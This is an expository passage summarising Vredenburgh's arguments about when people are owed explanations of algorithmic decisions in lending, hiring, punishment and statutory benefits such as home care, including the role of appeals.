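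The case for explaining a loan decision depends largely on how badly people need credit and whether they can get it elsewhere. Vredenburgh thinks that individual explanations matter more in a society where poorer people have to borrow to pay for education, and less if lenders use several different scoring models, because a person whom one model rejects may do well under another. A correctly refused applicant's strongest claim is to information that helps her plan, which the bank could provide without revealing its whole model.

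Vredenburgh also distinguishes harms and entitlements from benefits people compete for. She notes that American law treats credit like an entitlement and requires reasons for every refusal. An employer usually has to justify its hiring methods only when there is evidence of discrimination. As a rule of thumb, federal officials look for such evidence in a group whose selection rate is 80% or less of the highest group's rate. Auditors make the same comparison between groups under New York City's hiring law.

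The distinction is less convincing when many employers use similar software. Losing one job may not be a disaster, but Behm was rejected everywhere he applied. If the same kind of test excludes someone from most available jobs, that person has as much at stake as someone refused a loan.

Punishment has the strictest requirements. People must have been able to know the rule beforehand and avoid breaking it, and the court needs evidence about what the accused person did. A system that identified offenders from their neighbourhoods and friends would meet neither requirement, even if it were right 99.9% of the time. For high-stakes harms and entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

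Unlike a lender, an agency that provides a benefit guaranteed by law isn't free to choose its own criteria. Suppose a statute grants home care to anyone who can't dress or eat without help. A system is accurate only if its answers match those criteria, and an official who refuses someone should be able to say which of them she doesn't meet. If he can say only that the system is right 99% of the time, he has given her evidence that she probably doesn't qualify, but hasn't shown that the agency applied the statute to her. She also needs a way to appeal, since an explanation alone won't restore her care.
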